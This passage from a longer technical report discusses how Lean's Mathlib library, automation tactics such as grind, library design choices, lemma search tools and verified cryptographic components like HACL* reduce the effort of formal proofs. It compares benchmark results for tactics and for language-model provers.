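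Rothgang considers many of the basic results in that code suitable for Mathlib. If they are added, the Carleson team will have contributed part of the library, and the next theorem in harmonic analysis should take less work to formalize. Mathlib's growth can thus reduce the work needed for any given theorem while the big projects take as much effort as ever, because each team uses the time saved to try something harder.

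The two effects, reducing the work of a proof and widening what people attempt, also overlap. The longest chain of dependencies in Mathlib runs through 84 layers of declarations. Without the library, a small team that wanted to prove something at the top of such a chain would have to rebuild those layers first, and in practice it would not try. The library reduces the work enough to make the proof feasible for that team, which an outside observer would describe as widening what people attempt.

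Properly measuring the effort a library saves would require formalizing the same theorem with the same prover and two versions of the library. Existing repeat formalizations differ in too many other ways. For example, a team finished formalizing the odd order theorem, a major result in group theory, in Rocq in 2012, and Rothgang now also lists it among notable AI formalizations. Even if the AI formalization took far less human effort, better AI could explain the difference as easily as a better library.

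The formalization of Carleson's theorem bears on the argument about weaker provers because many of its 28 contributors were undergraduates or had no background in analysis. They could rely on Mathlib, and Lean checked everything they wrote. But they also had a blueprint, a detailed written proof divided into small linked statements that different people can formalize separately. Writing it required expert knowledge. By the arithmetic of the 12-step example, this division could account for much of the help the less experienced contributors received, and the project offers no way to separate the blueprint's effect from Mathlib's.

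## Tactics and decision procedures as expertise encoded once

Like the Carleson blueprint, a tactic passes an expert's method on to less experienced provers, but it works on goals its author never saw, while the blueprint covers only one theorem. For example, if three numbers add up to 3, their squares to 5 and their cubes to 7, then their fourth powers add up to 9. Someone who knows Newton's identities, which relate sums of powers to products of the numbers, can derive this in a few lines. *The grind tactic*, in The Lean Language Reference, proves it with the single word `grind`.

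That tactic uses Gröbner bases, a general method for working out which polynomial equations follow from others. Bruno Buchberger developed the method in the 1960s, and somebody had to program it for Lean. A prover that has never encountered the method can still call the tactic. The kernel checks the resulting proof term, as it does for every tactic.

### From rewriting to outside solvers

The `simp` tactic rewrites a goal using equations that library authors have tagged, such as n + 0 = n. It replaces each occurrence of an equation's left side with the right side until no equation applies. Choosing which equations to tag and which way round to state them takes expertise, because each rewrite goes in one direction and discards the old form. A poor choice can make the tactic run forever. In a 2018 post in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Gabriel Ebner gave the example of a proof that assumes both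 a = b and b = a, which would make `simp` loop.

`ring` proves equations without a database. It multiplies out both sides of an equation such as (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², collects like terms, puts them in a fixed order and compares the results. If an equation follows from the laws of commutative rings alone, the two sides come out the same. But `ring` does not use hypotheses, so it cannot prove x² = 9 from x = 3.

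Some tactics go further and implement a decision procedure, an algorithm that settles every question of a fixed kind. `linarith` does this for linear inequalities over the rational or real numbers. Given x + y ≤ 3 and x − y ≤ 1, it can prove x ≤ 2. It assumes the opposite, x > 2, and searches for multiples of the three inequalities that add up to a contradiction. Adding the two hypotheses gives 2x ≤ 4, and doubling the assumption gives 2x > 4, so 4 < 4. `linarith` finds the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 with an algorithm from linear programming, but the proof contains only the arithmetic needed to check them.

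Reasoning over the rationals misses some facts about integers. For example, 2x = 1 has a rational solution but no integer one. The `omega` tactic handles linear arithmetic over the integers and natural numbers. Its underlying algorithm is a full decision procedure, but Lean's developers first released the tactic without some of the steps, so it could fail on a few true statements. Nonlinear integer arithmetic, in which variables can multiply each other, is undecidable, so no program can settle every question about it (de Moura, 2025, *The grind Tactic*).

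Programs also do arithmetic on bit vectors, fixed-length strings of bits. Two 32-bit variables have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values, too many to try one by one. The `bv_decide` tactic turns a goal about bit vectors into a formula of true-or-false variables and calls a SAT solver, a highly optimised program for finding values that satisfy such formulas. If no values can violate the goal, the solver returns a certificate, which Lean verifies. In the tactic's original version, Lean ran the certificate checker as compiled code to save time, so anyone relying on the result also had to trust Lean's compiler.

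Other tactics search without a guarantee of success. `aesop` applies rules that library authors register, which can be theorems, rewriting steps or entire tactics. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) describes `aesop`'s method as best-first search, which builds a tree of possible rule applications and extends the most promising branch.

A hammer uses a powerful prover outside the proof assistant. In *lean SMT*, Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues list its three parts: a premise selector, a translator into the outside prover's logic, and a module that reconstructs the result as a proof the kernel can check. They quote success rates of 40 percent on Mizar's library and 47 percent on Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. LeanHammer, for instance, sends selected lemmas to the prover Zipperposition and keeps only the list of lemmas used in its proof. Duper, a less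 powerful prover written in Lean, then has to find its own proof from that short list.

### One goal through `grind`

Kim Morrison and de Moura released `grind` in August 2025. It combines several of these methods in one program and needs no outside solver. The following goal, adapted from two examples in the Lean manual, is small enough to follow all the way through:

```lean
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1
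def g (n : Nat) : Nat := n - 1

@[grind =] theorem gf (n : Nat) : g (f n) = n := rfl

example (c : Bool) (a b d : Nat)
    (h : (if c then f a else f b) = d) :
    g d = a ∨ g d = b := by
  grind
```

The lemma `gf` states that subtracting one undoes adding one, and its tag makes it available to `grind`. The goal is to show that if d is f a or f b, depending on c, then g d is a or b.

`grind` always works by contradiction, so it assumes that `g d` equals neither `a` nor `b`. The manual compares `grind`'s working memory to a whiteboard on which several engines share facts.

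The congruence closure engine groups equal terms into classes. It uses the hypothesis `h` to put d in the same class as the `if` expression. It also applies the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs, so if d and f a end up in the same class, g d and g (f a) will too. The Lean Language Reference's *Congruence Closure* contrasts this with `simp`, which replaces one form of a term with another. Congruence closure keeps every form, so the direction of an equation doesn't matter. Here it soon gets stuck because nothing determines which branch of the `if` applies.

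`grind` brings in lemmas by E-matching. `gf` holds for every natural number, so it has infinitely many instances, and `grind` can't add them all. It adds an instance only when a term on the whiteboard matches the lemma's pattern, g (f n). The match can use known equalities, so g d would count if the class of d contained a term of the form f n, but it doesn't contain one yet.

When neither engine can make further progress, `grind` splits the problem into cases on c. If c is true, the `if` expression equals f a, so d and f a join the same class. Now g d matches the pattern with n = a, and E-matching adds the instance g (f a) = a. Congruence closure then puts g d in the same class as a, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. If c is false, the same steps with b in place of a also lead to a contradiction. Both cases are impossible, so the goal holds, and `grind` assembles a proof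 term for the kernel.

Case splitting takes the most computation. A similar `if` goal in the Lean Language Reference's *Case Analysis* needs exactly one split, but each further level multiplies the number of branches, so ten two-way splits in a row could produce 1,024. `grind` therefore stops at a depth limit. Its developers warn against using it on problems such as a 200-variable Sudoku, which may need millions of splits, and recommend `bv_decide` for those.

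E-matching also depends on a good pattern. If f b = a and f c = a, then b = c, because g undoes f. `grind` fails to prove this with `gf` as tagged above, since the goal contains no g to match. The Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching* shows that changing the pattern to f n solves the problem. Patterns can also match too easily. In another of the manual's examples, three reasonable lemmas about lists keep triggering one another and endlessly generate longer terms.

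Congruence closure alone can decide whether an equation without variables follows from other such equations. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that adding general lemmas by E-matching makes it at best a semi-decision procedure, which can find proofs of true statements but may never stop on false ones. A timeout therefore doesn't show whether the goal is false, a lemma needs a better pattern, or the search needs more time.

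### How much tactics prove on their own

In *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, Clune, Barbosa and Avigad (2026) tested several tactics on 9,904 theorems from Lean's own libraries and Mathlib. They gave each tactic 30 seconds per theorem and supplied the lemmas used in the existing proof. The tests therefore left out the work of finding the right lemmas, which the prover or a premise selector would normally do.

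Two of the tactics call cvc5, an SMT solver, which combines a SAT solver with decision procedures for areas such as arithmetic. lean-smt translates cvc5's proof into Lean mostly step by step. Clune and colleagues' QuerySMT extracts only the useful intermediate facts that cvc5 derived, which they call hints. `grind` is supposed to prove the hints, and Duper uses them to prove the theorem. The finished script no longer calls cvc5, which makes it more stable, because a change as small as renaming a variable can make an SMT solver fail.

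| Theorems about | Number | cvc5, unchecked | QuerySMT | `grind` | lean-smt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | 2,058 | 55% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| Natural numbers | 3,270 | 45% | 27% | 25% | 1% |
| Lists | 4,576 | 19% | 16% | 10% | 10% |

QuerySMT counts as succeeding when Duper completes the proof assuming cvc5's hints, even if `grind` cannot prove them all. Across the 9,904 problems, `grind` failed on some of the hints about 5 percent of the time. lean-smt scored 1 percent because it had no special support for natural numbers. For lists, `grind` initially scored 32 percent, but Clune and colleagues found that it had proved some theorems by citing the theorems themselves, which were tagged for its use. When they reran it in each theorem's original setting, where those citations were unavailable, it scored 10 percent.

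Given the right lemmas, then, a program without a language model proves about a quarter of these theorems about numbers. When Clune and colleagues withheld the hints from Duper, its success rate on integers fell from 41 to 23 percent. This result is more relevant to the argument about weaker provers, because it shows that a few intermediate facts from cvc5, a much stronger prover, nearly doubled what Duper could prove. It is a small-scale example of premise 2, except that cvc5 had to solve each problem first and its hints were specific to that problem, whereas a library's lemmas have to be written before anyone has seen the problem.

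Software verification suits tactics better. A program verifier turns code and its specification into verification conditions, logical statements that together imply that the code meets the specification. He and colleagues collected 754 of them, including 504 from Velvet, a verifier for ordinary programs, and 192 from a tool for distributed protocols. They wrote another 20 goals themselves. `grind` proved 85 percent of the total, lean-smt 57 percent and Duper 55 percent.

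Their own tactic, crush, proved 92 percent. It also calls cvc5, but unlike lean-smt, it can translate functions that take other functions as inputs, and users can extend it to translate new definitions. To obtain a proof for the kernel, it either replays cvc5's steps or runs tactics such as `grind` and `omega` on the facts that cvc5 used. Replay alone produced only 241 proofs, largely because cvc5 cannot write out its reasoning about arrays and some other subjects in the required format. The two methods together produced 693. If crush had accepted cvc5's answers without requiring kernel-checked proofs, it would have settled 709 conditions, only 16 more.

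`grind` is far faster, however. On the Velvet conditions that both tactics proved, it averaged 26 milliseconds and crush averaged 461. `grind` also proved nine conditions that crush missed. It is sensible to try `grind` first and call crush on whatever is left, which would prove 702 of the 754 conditions.

Verification conditions are a different kind of problem, often long but routine, so the jump from 26 to 85 percent shouldn't be read as progress in `grind`, even though He and colleagues used a newer version of Lean. Proving 92 percent of conditions also doesn't mean verifying 92 percent of programs, because a program needs all of its conditions proved. If a program has 20 conditions and a tactic proves each one independently with probability 0.92, it proves all of them 19 percent of the time. At 0.85, it does so 4 percent of the time. In the other cases, a person or a model has to prove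 the remaining conditions.

### When extra help breaks a proof

In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) tested whether the `grind` tactic proves more when given extra lemmas. On 1,484 problems from Numina, a collection of competition mathematics, `grind` proved 76 unaided and 83 when they added lemmas they already knew to be relevant.

With the extra lemmas, `grind` proved 27 new problems but lost 20 of the 76 it had proved before, a net gain of seven. The new lemmas triggered so many further instances through E-matching that the search grew out of control. A larger library can therefore make proofs harder to find even when every added lemma is relevant. A simple remedy is to run `grind` without the extra lemmas first and add them only if it fails. This keeps the original 76 and adds the 27, for a total of 103, but requires a second run after every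 failure.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to improve `grind`'s search by discarding lemma instances that were unlikely to appear in the finished proof. On 855 held-out theorems, this raised the number proved from 831 to 833 and cut running time by about 5 percent. The extra proofs were of near-identical theorems about square roots, and training on 20 times as much data brought no improvement.

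Wang and colleagues tried to predict good case splits and failed. They recorded 4,120 points at which `grind` had several possible splits and reran the proof with each alternative. At 675 of these points, the split that `grind` chose led to a timeout, and at 97 of those, a different split completed the proof. They tested four ways of picking the better split from features visible in advance, such as the number of cases each split creates. These methods picked a successful split 30 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for picking an alternative at random.

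One of the predictors had done well on ordinary decisions, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues concluded that the features cannot be used to predict whether a split will make a branch explode, and that the only way to find out is to run the split. They therefore had `grind` try each split on a copy of the goal, which involves no learning. With a limit of 15 seconds per trial, this rescued 90 percent of the 97 cases and took less time than `grind` normally spent on its bad choice before timing out.

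They then ran this version on 44 theorems that contained at least one such decision. Ordinary `grind` proved 39. When `grind` always used trial splits, it proved the remaining five but failed on two it had proved before, because the first split that succeeds in a trial is not always the best one for the whole proof. When it used trial splits only after ordinary `grind` had failed, it proved all 44. They chose these theorems because a better split was available, so the result is weak evidence about theorems in general.

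The result is moderately encouraging for weaker provers. None of the trained models could choose the right split in advance, but trying each one takes only computing time, and a failed trial does no harm.

### What tactics leave to the prover

Even with relevant lemmas and a second attempt, `grind` would leave 1,381 of the 1,484 competition problems unproved. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to a missing idea, such as an intermediate step or a construction, that no existing lemma could supply.

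Induction is a common example. cvc5 does not attempt it by default, and Clune and colleagues suspect this is partly why it proved so few of the theorems about lists. A prover has to decide what to do induction on, and often has to find a stronger statement for the induction to go through. The property "good" in Buss's construction is one such statement. Once the prover has written it down, each step of the induction is easy, but a tactic that only works with the terms already in the goal is unlikely to produce it.

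In program verification, much of the thinking happens before there is anything for a tactic to prove. Somebody has to write the specification and usually an invariant for each loop. An invariant is a statement that remains true every time the loop repeats. If it is too weak, some verification conditions will be false, and no tactic can prove them.

Strong provers divide the work in much the same way. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, relied on the tactics that people use. De Moura reproduces a call it made to `nlinarith`, which extends `linarith` to some nonlinear inequalities. AlphaProof supplied an inequality involving rounded-down numbers, and the tactic did the algebra. A weaker model could make the same call if it could come up with the inequality.

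None of the three comparisons above involved a language model, so they do not show how much a small model gains from calling tactics. The earlier 12-step example gives a rough estimate. If one tactic call replaces eight of the 12 steps, four steps and the call remain. A prover that gets each step right half the time then needs 32 attempts on average instead of 4,096, while one that gets each step right nine times in ten needs 1.7 instead of 3.5. This assumes that every step is equally hard, but tactics mostly take over the routine steps. If one of those four steps needs an idea that the weaker prover never has, the prover will fail however often it tries.

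## Designing a library so that automation can use it

A lemma helps a tactic only if the tactic can detect where it applies. In the earlier example, `grind` could not prove that b = c until somebody gave a lemma a different pattern, leaving its statement and proof unchanged. Two libraries can therefore contain the same theorems and still leave a prover with very different amounts of work. In the break-even formula, good design lowers c₁, the effort a proof takes with the library, but raises F, because somebody has to work out the design.

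### One form for each concept

For a natural number n, n ≠ 0 and 0 < n mean the same thing. If a library's lemmas are split between the two forms, a prover that has derived n ≠ 0 needs an extra step before it can apply a lemma that requires 0 < n. A lemma about three nonzero numbers has eight possible versions, so the library must either include all eight or leave the conversions to its users. Converting between these two forms is easy, but connecting Isabelle's two developments of polynomials takes substantial work.

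Library authors can make lemmas easier for automation to use by choosing one normal form for each concept and stating every lemma in that form. This matters a great deal for `simp`, which rewrites the inner parts of an expression first. If `simp` already uses the equation n + 0 = n, it will never apply a lemma about f(n + 0), because it will already have rewritten n + 0 to n. The lemma is true and a human reader would see nothing wrong with it, so Mathlib's contributors catch such cases with a linter, a program that checks code against a project's rules.

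Weaker tactics are also often enough when every proof of a certain kind has the same predictable shape. Baanen and colleagues found that they could almost always replace tactics built on `aesop`'s general search with simpler ones such as `fun_prop`, which ran noticeably faster.

### Hiding how a definition is built

Some definitions are convenient to write down but awkward to reason about. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) gives a good example from modal logic, which adds operators such as "possibly" to ordinary logic. "Possibly p" is true at a state if p is true at some state reachable from it. Girlando and Montesi build all their formulas from a few basic operators, so proofs about the whole language have fewer cases to check. For example, they define "φ and ψ" as an abbreviation for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ).

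When a tactic expands the abbreviations, though, the statement that "φ or A" is equivalent to "φ or B" becomes a formula with five negations and seven disjunctions. Girlando and Montesi therefore proved a lemma for each abbreviated operator, stating its usual meaning. For example, "φ and ψ" is true at a state exactly when both φ and ψ are. These lemmas let `grind` work with "and" and "implies" directly, regardless of how the library encodes them.

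Library designers can also mark a Lean definition as irreducible, which stops tactics from expanding it. This saves time because comparing expanded terms can take a lot of computation. But later proofs then depend entirely on the library's lemmas about the definition, so a missing lemma delays everyone who needs it.

### Treating failed automation as a design fault

The modal logic development is part of the Lean Computer Science Library (CSLib), which builds on Mathlib. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) explains that CSLib's contributors choose definitions and theorem statements so that `grind` can handle the routine proofs. If proofs about a concept keep needing special treatment, the paper calls this a "design smell". The interface may be badly divided, the definition may not suit the usual proofs, or an important lemma may be missing. Fixing the library,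 instead of writing out one difficult proof by hand, helps every later proof about that concept.

CSLib's treatment of automata shows how a library's design can help automation. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and a standard construction turns it into a deterministic one that tracks the whole set of possible states. CSLib treats nondeterministic automata as a special case of labelled transition systems, a general model of states and labelled steps between them, so lemmas about transition systems apply to them too. The proof that the original and deterministic automata accept the same inputs needed only one short command to set up the goal and a call to `grind`.

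Wang and colleagues found that extra lemmas can also make `grind` fail on goals it would otherwise prove. CSLib's contributors restrict some of their more aggressive rules to the part of the library that needs them. They also test for combinations of annotations that generate too many lemma instances.

Girlando and Montesi took similar care with `modal`, a set of lemmas that a prover loads by writing `grind [modal]`. They left out the rules that expand the most general modal operators, because these make `grind` reason about all reachable states and can greatly enlarge the search. A prover that needs these rules can add them by name. Later logics inherit the set and add lemmas for their own operators, so a prover can use the same command for each logic.

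### What the line counts can show

Adding `grind` to existing proofs in CSLib shortened them by an average of 7.1 lines per theorem. That average covers only 24 of the 338 declarations that use `grind`, because the other 314 used it from their first commit and have no earlier version for comparison. The largest reductions, 15 to 39 lines, were in proofs about bisimilarity, which holds between two systems that can match each other's steps indefinitely. Henson and Montesi also report that their development of System F, a small programming language used in research on types, has about 45 percent fewer lines than the Rocq development they modelled it on.

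The average of 7.1 lines comes from only 24 declarations, which may well be unrepresentative, since contributors have little reason to add `grind` to a proof where it doesn't help. The 338 are also all successes, so they don't show how often `grind` fails. The System F comparison changes the proof assistant, the tactics and the supporting library at once, and its authors had a finished development to follow. Henson and Montesi acknowledge that line counts leave out trade-offs in speed, readability and stability.

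None of these figures isolates the effect of the design. A direct test would run the same tactic on the same theorems in two versions of the library, only one with the carefully chosen interfaces. Writing one call is easier for a prover than writing 39 lines, but Henson and Montesi did not test how weak a prover could be and still complete either proof.

The modal logic library has a clearer before-and-after comparison, because CSLib already contained two of the logics:

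| Logic | Lines before | Lines after | Theorems before | Theorems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy–Milner logic | 686 | 224 | 43 | 12 |
| Basic modal logic | 980 | 596 | 69 | 39 |

Hennessy–Milner logic describes which steps a system can take next, and the new version is shorter even though it can express more. But the table counts only the code specific to each logic and omits the shared framework. The two logics together became 846 lines shorter, so if the framework is longer than that, the total amount of code has grown so far. Each further logic derived from the framework saves more lines, and Girlando and Montesi have already derived a third, for reasoning about past and future.

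They also applied the framework to algebra. The radical of an ideal I is the set of elements with some power in I. If taking a power counts as a step from one element to another, an element belongs to the radical exactly when "possibly I" is true at that element. It then follows from general laws about "possibly" that taking the radical twice gives the same result as taking it once. Mathlib already had that theorem, so this saved no work, but it shows that a well-chosen interface can make lemmas useful in a field they were not written for.

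### Type classes and the cost of looking

A lemma about commutative monoids (sets with a commutative, associative operation and an identity element) applies to the natural numbers only if Lean can confirm that they form one. Authors declare such facts through type classes, and Lean searches the declarations automatically. How authors divide up the classes affects how long the search takes.

Mathlib formerly had a single class for commutative monoids with a compatible order. It now has separate classes for the operation, the order and their compatibility:

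```lean
-- bundled
[OrderedCommMonoid M]

-- unbundled
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The bundled version is shorter, but the number of classes multiplies. Four kinds of algebraic structure and three kinds of order would need 12 combined classes, while the unbundled design needs only the original seven and a few compatibility conditions. When Lean looked for a commutative monoid under the old bundled design, it also searched the ordered classes, since every ordered commutative monoid is a commutative monoid.

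Failed searches take the longest, because Lean reports failure only after trying every possibility. They are also common, because tactics try many lemmas that turn out not to apply. For example, the lemma that a/a = 1 for every element of a group doesn't apply to a field, which is not a group under multiplication because zero has no inverse. The `field_simp` tactic, which simplifies expressions in fields, excludes lemmas like this so that it doesn't waste time on them.

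Baanen and colleagues report that unbundling the ordered classes cut the time Lean spent on type-class searches by 20 percent and made Mathlib compile 6 percent faster. A similar change to the classes for structure-preserving functions made searches 33 percent faster and reduced the instructions needed to build Mathlib by 19 percent. The drawback of the first change is that statements about ordered monoids now need three assumptions instead of one.

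Mathlib's developers still prefer bundled classes where practical, because they are concise. For the ordered classes, the trade-off changed when Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4. A design that suits the current automation may therefore not suit a later version, which adds to the work of maintaining the library.

### Finding the right lemma

Good interfaces don't help a prover that can't find the lemma it needs among irrelevant imported declarations.

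Premise selection starts from the current goal. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes LeanPremise, the selector built for LeanHammer. LeanPremise converts the goal and every available lemma into lists of numbers, then returns the lemmas whose numbers are closest to the goal's. It was trained on existing proofs so that a goal's numbers would resemble those of the lemmas its proof uses. With LeanPremise, LeanHammer proved 21 percent more goals than with earlier selectors.

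The selector reads each lemma's full name, its statement and any documentation. Zhu and colleagues put every statement into a normal form for the neural network, removing special notation so that the same lemma looks the same wherever it appears.

Semantic search starts from a description in words. *LeanExplore* (Asher, 2025) ranks Lean declarations by their meaning, keywords and how closely they connect to other declarations. Names and documentation matter here too. Anyone who knows that `Nat.add_comm` states that the order of addition doesn't matter can guess what `Nat.mul_comm` states, but *Lean Finder* (2025) lists inconsistent naming among the obstacles for Lean users.

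A search engine can supply descriptions that a library lacks. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe every Mathlib declaration in plain words. The model started with declarations that depend on no others, so each later description could draw on earlier ones.

*Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and coding agents typically search with queries of about 15 tokens (words or parts of words), while the descriptions used to train search engines have a median length of 82. In one example, the target was the theorem that constant functions are even. A detailed description ranked it first, but the query "constant function invariant under input negation" ranked it seventh.

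Lu and colleagues trained a model to write short, vague queries for known declarations. They rewarded it when the search engine ranked the right declaration between sixth and 100th, provided another model confirmed that the query still matched the declaration. They then retrained the search engine on these queries. The retrained engine put the right declaration in the top ten for 89.3 percent of 810 human-written queries, compared with 78.0 percent for the best earlier engine.

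A proof often needs several lemmas that the theorem's statement doesn't mention. For a prime p, the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored into smaller polynomials with integer coefficients. Three Mathlib lemmas prove this quickly, but two of them are about cyclotomic polynomials, which the problem doesn't mention. In its reasoning mode, LeanSearch v2 uses a language model to sketch a proof, searches for a lemma for each step, and revises the sketch if Mathlib lacks the lemmas it needs.

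Gao and colleagues tested this mode on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib. The top ten results contained 46.1 percent of the lemmas needed (counting interchangeable ones as one), compared with 9.3 percent for the best premise selector, which looks only for help with the immediate goal. But only 30.4 percent of the theorems had everything needed for a proof in the top ten.

### Does better search produce more proofs?

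Both teams also tested search tools with language models on FATE-H, a set of 100 hard algebra problems. Gao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fixed loop that returned Lean's error messages after each failure. Lu and colleagues used the newer Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, an agent that chooses its own steps.

| Search tool | Sonnet 4.5 in a fixed loop | Sonnet 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34.0% |
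| LeanExplore | – | 27.3% |
| Lean Finder | 12% | 30.7% |
| LeanSearch v2, ordinary search | 14% | 36.0% |
| LeanSearch v2, reasoning mode | 20% | – |
| Lean Finder V2 | – | 39.3% |

LeanSearch v2's ordinary search raised Sonnet 4.5's score by ten percentage points and Sonnet 5's by only two. This fits the argument that weaker provers benefit more, but Sonnet 4.5's baseline gave it only the goal, whereas Sonnet 5 could already search Mathlib's files by keyword. Part of Sonnet 4.5's gain may therefore come from having any access to the library. Even with the best search, Sonnet 4.5 still proved fewer problems than Sonnet 5 did without a dedicated search tool.

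Two of the tools made Sonnet 5 perform worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that, on a fixed budget, reading poor results takes more effort than it saves, and that the model has already memorized much of Mathlib.

### Where tactics and language models need different things

Much of what helps a tactic should also help a language model. If each concept has one form, a model has fewer conversions to write, and if `grind` can finish the routine steps, the model doesn't have to. This is an inference, because neither team tested the same model with two differently designed versions of a library.

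The clearest difference is that language models rely on a lemma's name and documentation. `simp` and `grind` match the form of its statement, so they work equally well if the name is meaningless and the documentation is missing. Lu and colleagues credit Claude Code's strong results on short queries partly to its memory of Mathlib's naming. Renaming a lemma leaves its annotations intact, but a model may keep using the old name.

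Unbundled classes may also suit Lean better than they suit a language model. They make Lean's searches faster, but a model has more assumptions to read and write in each statement. Neither Baanen and colleagues nor the two search teams measured whether the extra assumptions cause more mistakes.

The best selection of lemmas also depends on the prover. Zhu and colleagues removed 479 basic logical facts from LeanPremise's suggestions because LeanHammer never needs to be given them. A model that writes out each proof step might need some of them.

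Heavy use of tactics also hides how a proof works. A proof that consists only of `grind` doesn't name the lemmas it used, so a person or model reading it learns little about which ones matter. Zhu and colleagues had to recover such lemmas from the finished proof terms when they collected training data. Library authors can use `grind?` to list the lemmas that a successful call used. They could keep the short call in the proof and publish the list alongside it.

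## Verified cryptographic and systems components in production software

Companies often run verified software without using its proof. This makes their customers safer, but it doesn't make the next proof any easier to write. Mathlib's users, by contrast, import its lemmas into their own proofs. Verified components in production therefore support the argument for building a library once, but only where adopters reuse more than the code.

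### Code, contracts and generators

In code reuse, an adopter runs a verified component like any other software, and the proof stays with its authors.

Contract reuse takes place inside a new proof. A component's contract has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which then holds when the component finishes. The following invented contract belongs to a function that encrypts a message with a secret key and a nonce, a number that must not repeat under the same key:

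```text
seal(key, n, message) returns c
  requires: no earlier call used n with this key
  ensures:  open(key, n, c) = message
```

Suppose a messaging program keeps a counter i and encrypts each message with i as the nonce. Proving that every recipient can recover the original message requires one invariant, that all nonces used so far are smaller than i. This means i is new, so the call to `seal` meets its precondition. By the postcondition, opening the ciphertext gives back the message. The program then increments i, so all nonces used so far, including the latest, are again smaller than i.

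That argument depends on the counter but not on how `seal` works, though the proof of `seal` may run to thousands of lines. If the counter is a 32-bit integer that returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295, the invariant fails, and the proof can't be completed until somebody adds a check.

In generator reuse, somebody proves once that a program turns every valid description into correct code. Later users write a description and get new verified code without writing a proof.

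Contracts and generators make later proofs easier, including any that language models write about larger systems. Running the code does not.

### Who reuses what

| Component | What it does | Adopter | What the adopter reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | Cryptographic routines in C | Firefox, Python | Code |
| EverCrypt | Common interface to HACL\* and to faster assembly routines | WireGuard, private-network software in the Linux kernel | Code |
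| EverCrypt | As above | Verified programs by EverCrypt's own developers | Code and contracts |
| EverParse | Generates code that reads binary data | Microsoft Azure | Generator |
| Fiat-Crypto | Generates arithmetic for cryptography | BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library | Generated code |
| s2n-bignum | Large-number arithmetic in assembly | AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library | Mainly code |
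| CompCert | Compiles C to machine code | Authors of verified C programs | Contract |
| Mathlib | Formalized mathematics | SampCert, Amazon's privacy library | Definitions and lemmas |

HACL\*, EverCrypt and EverParse come from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. *Project Everest*, a retrospective by Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues (2025), reports about 1.3 million lines written in F\*, a language for programs and their proofs. In HACL\* alone, 245,000 lines of source and proof produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Some of the work was very slow. One team member spent more than six months on a verified doubly linked list, a basic data structure.

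F\* sends most of its proof obligations to Z3, an automatic solver, and accepts the answers without a proof term that a small kernel could recheck. Anyone who relies on these results therefore trusts more software than a Lean user does.

Firefox was the first major adopter of HACL\*. Mozilla (2017) announced in September that the browser's test version included HACL\*'s code for Curve25519, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. Later releases of Mozilla's security library added encryption and authentication routines from HACL\* (MozillaWiki, *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL*), and by June 2025 around 17 of the library's algorithms came from HACL\*. After a security flaw, Python adopted HACL\*'s hash functions and later its message authentication.

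These adopters copy a handful of C files into their own source code. Brzuska and colleagues made the generated C readable partly so that adopters could maintain it without the proofs if the original team disappeared. This reassured adopters, but the proof no longer applies once someone edits the C by hand. EverCrypt can choose the fastest implementation for a given processor, with a proof that the choice is safe, but so far no outside adopter has asked for that feature. Most already had their own unverified code for making the choice.

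Because unverified callers can't prove that they meet preconditions, the Everest team turned many preconditions into runtime checks. They also wrapped some components in safer interfaces. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) describes HACL\*'s original interface for hashing data in blocks as "wildly unsafe" to call from unverified C. The remedy was a generic, verified interface that manages the blocks itself. It works for many algorithms, so the team didn't have to write and prove a separate copy for each.

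EverCrypt's contracts have had far fewer users than its code. Microsoft's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* names one verified client, a Merkle tree library, alongside several outside users such as Firefox and WireGuard. A Merkle tree condenses many records into a single hash. The library's developers proved that finding two sets of records with the same final hash also yields a collision in the underlying hash function. Their proof relied on EverCrypt's contract, which leaves out the details of each hash function. Brzuska and colleagues found that this made such proofs cleaner because the solver had fewer irrelevant facts to process. The team also used EverCrypt to build verified code for the encrypted part of two internet protocols, TLS 1.3 and QUIC.

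CompCert offers another kind of contract, that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source does. *The Last Mile* (2019) mentions cryptographic C code that was verified with the Verified Software Toolchain and can be compiled with CompCert, so that the proof about the C program carries over to the machine code. HACL\* users can also choose CompCert, but HACL\* matches the fastest unverified C only when compiled with an unverified compiler.

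seL4 is an operating-system kernel with an Isabelle proof of its C code, so programs that run on it could in principle rely on its contract. Adopting it is a much larger step than copying a few files. Brzuska and colleagues chose web security partly because adopters could take their components one at a time, whereas a verified operating system would have required replacing the whole software stack.

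SampCert reuses proofs most directly, because its own proofs build on Mathlib's. The proofs about StarkWare's programming language Cairo also depend heavily on Mathlib. According to Lean, Amazon's data-analysis service, AWS Clean Rooms, runs the privacy algorithms that SampCert verifies. Amazon's customers only run the resulting code and don't reuse the proofs.

Cryspen (2025), a company that supplies verified cryptography, reports that Google's engineers can make superficial changes to its code and rerun the proof tools themselves. For more complex changes, verification engineers have to fix the proofs. This is some evidence that an existing proof makes small repairs routine for people who could not have written it.

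### What the next case costs with a generator

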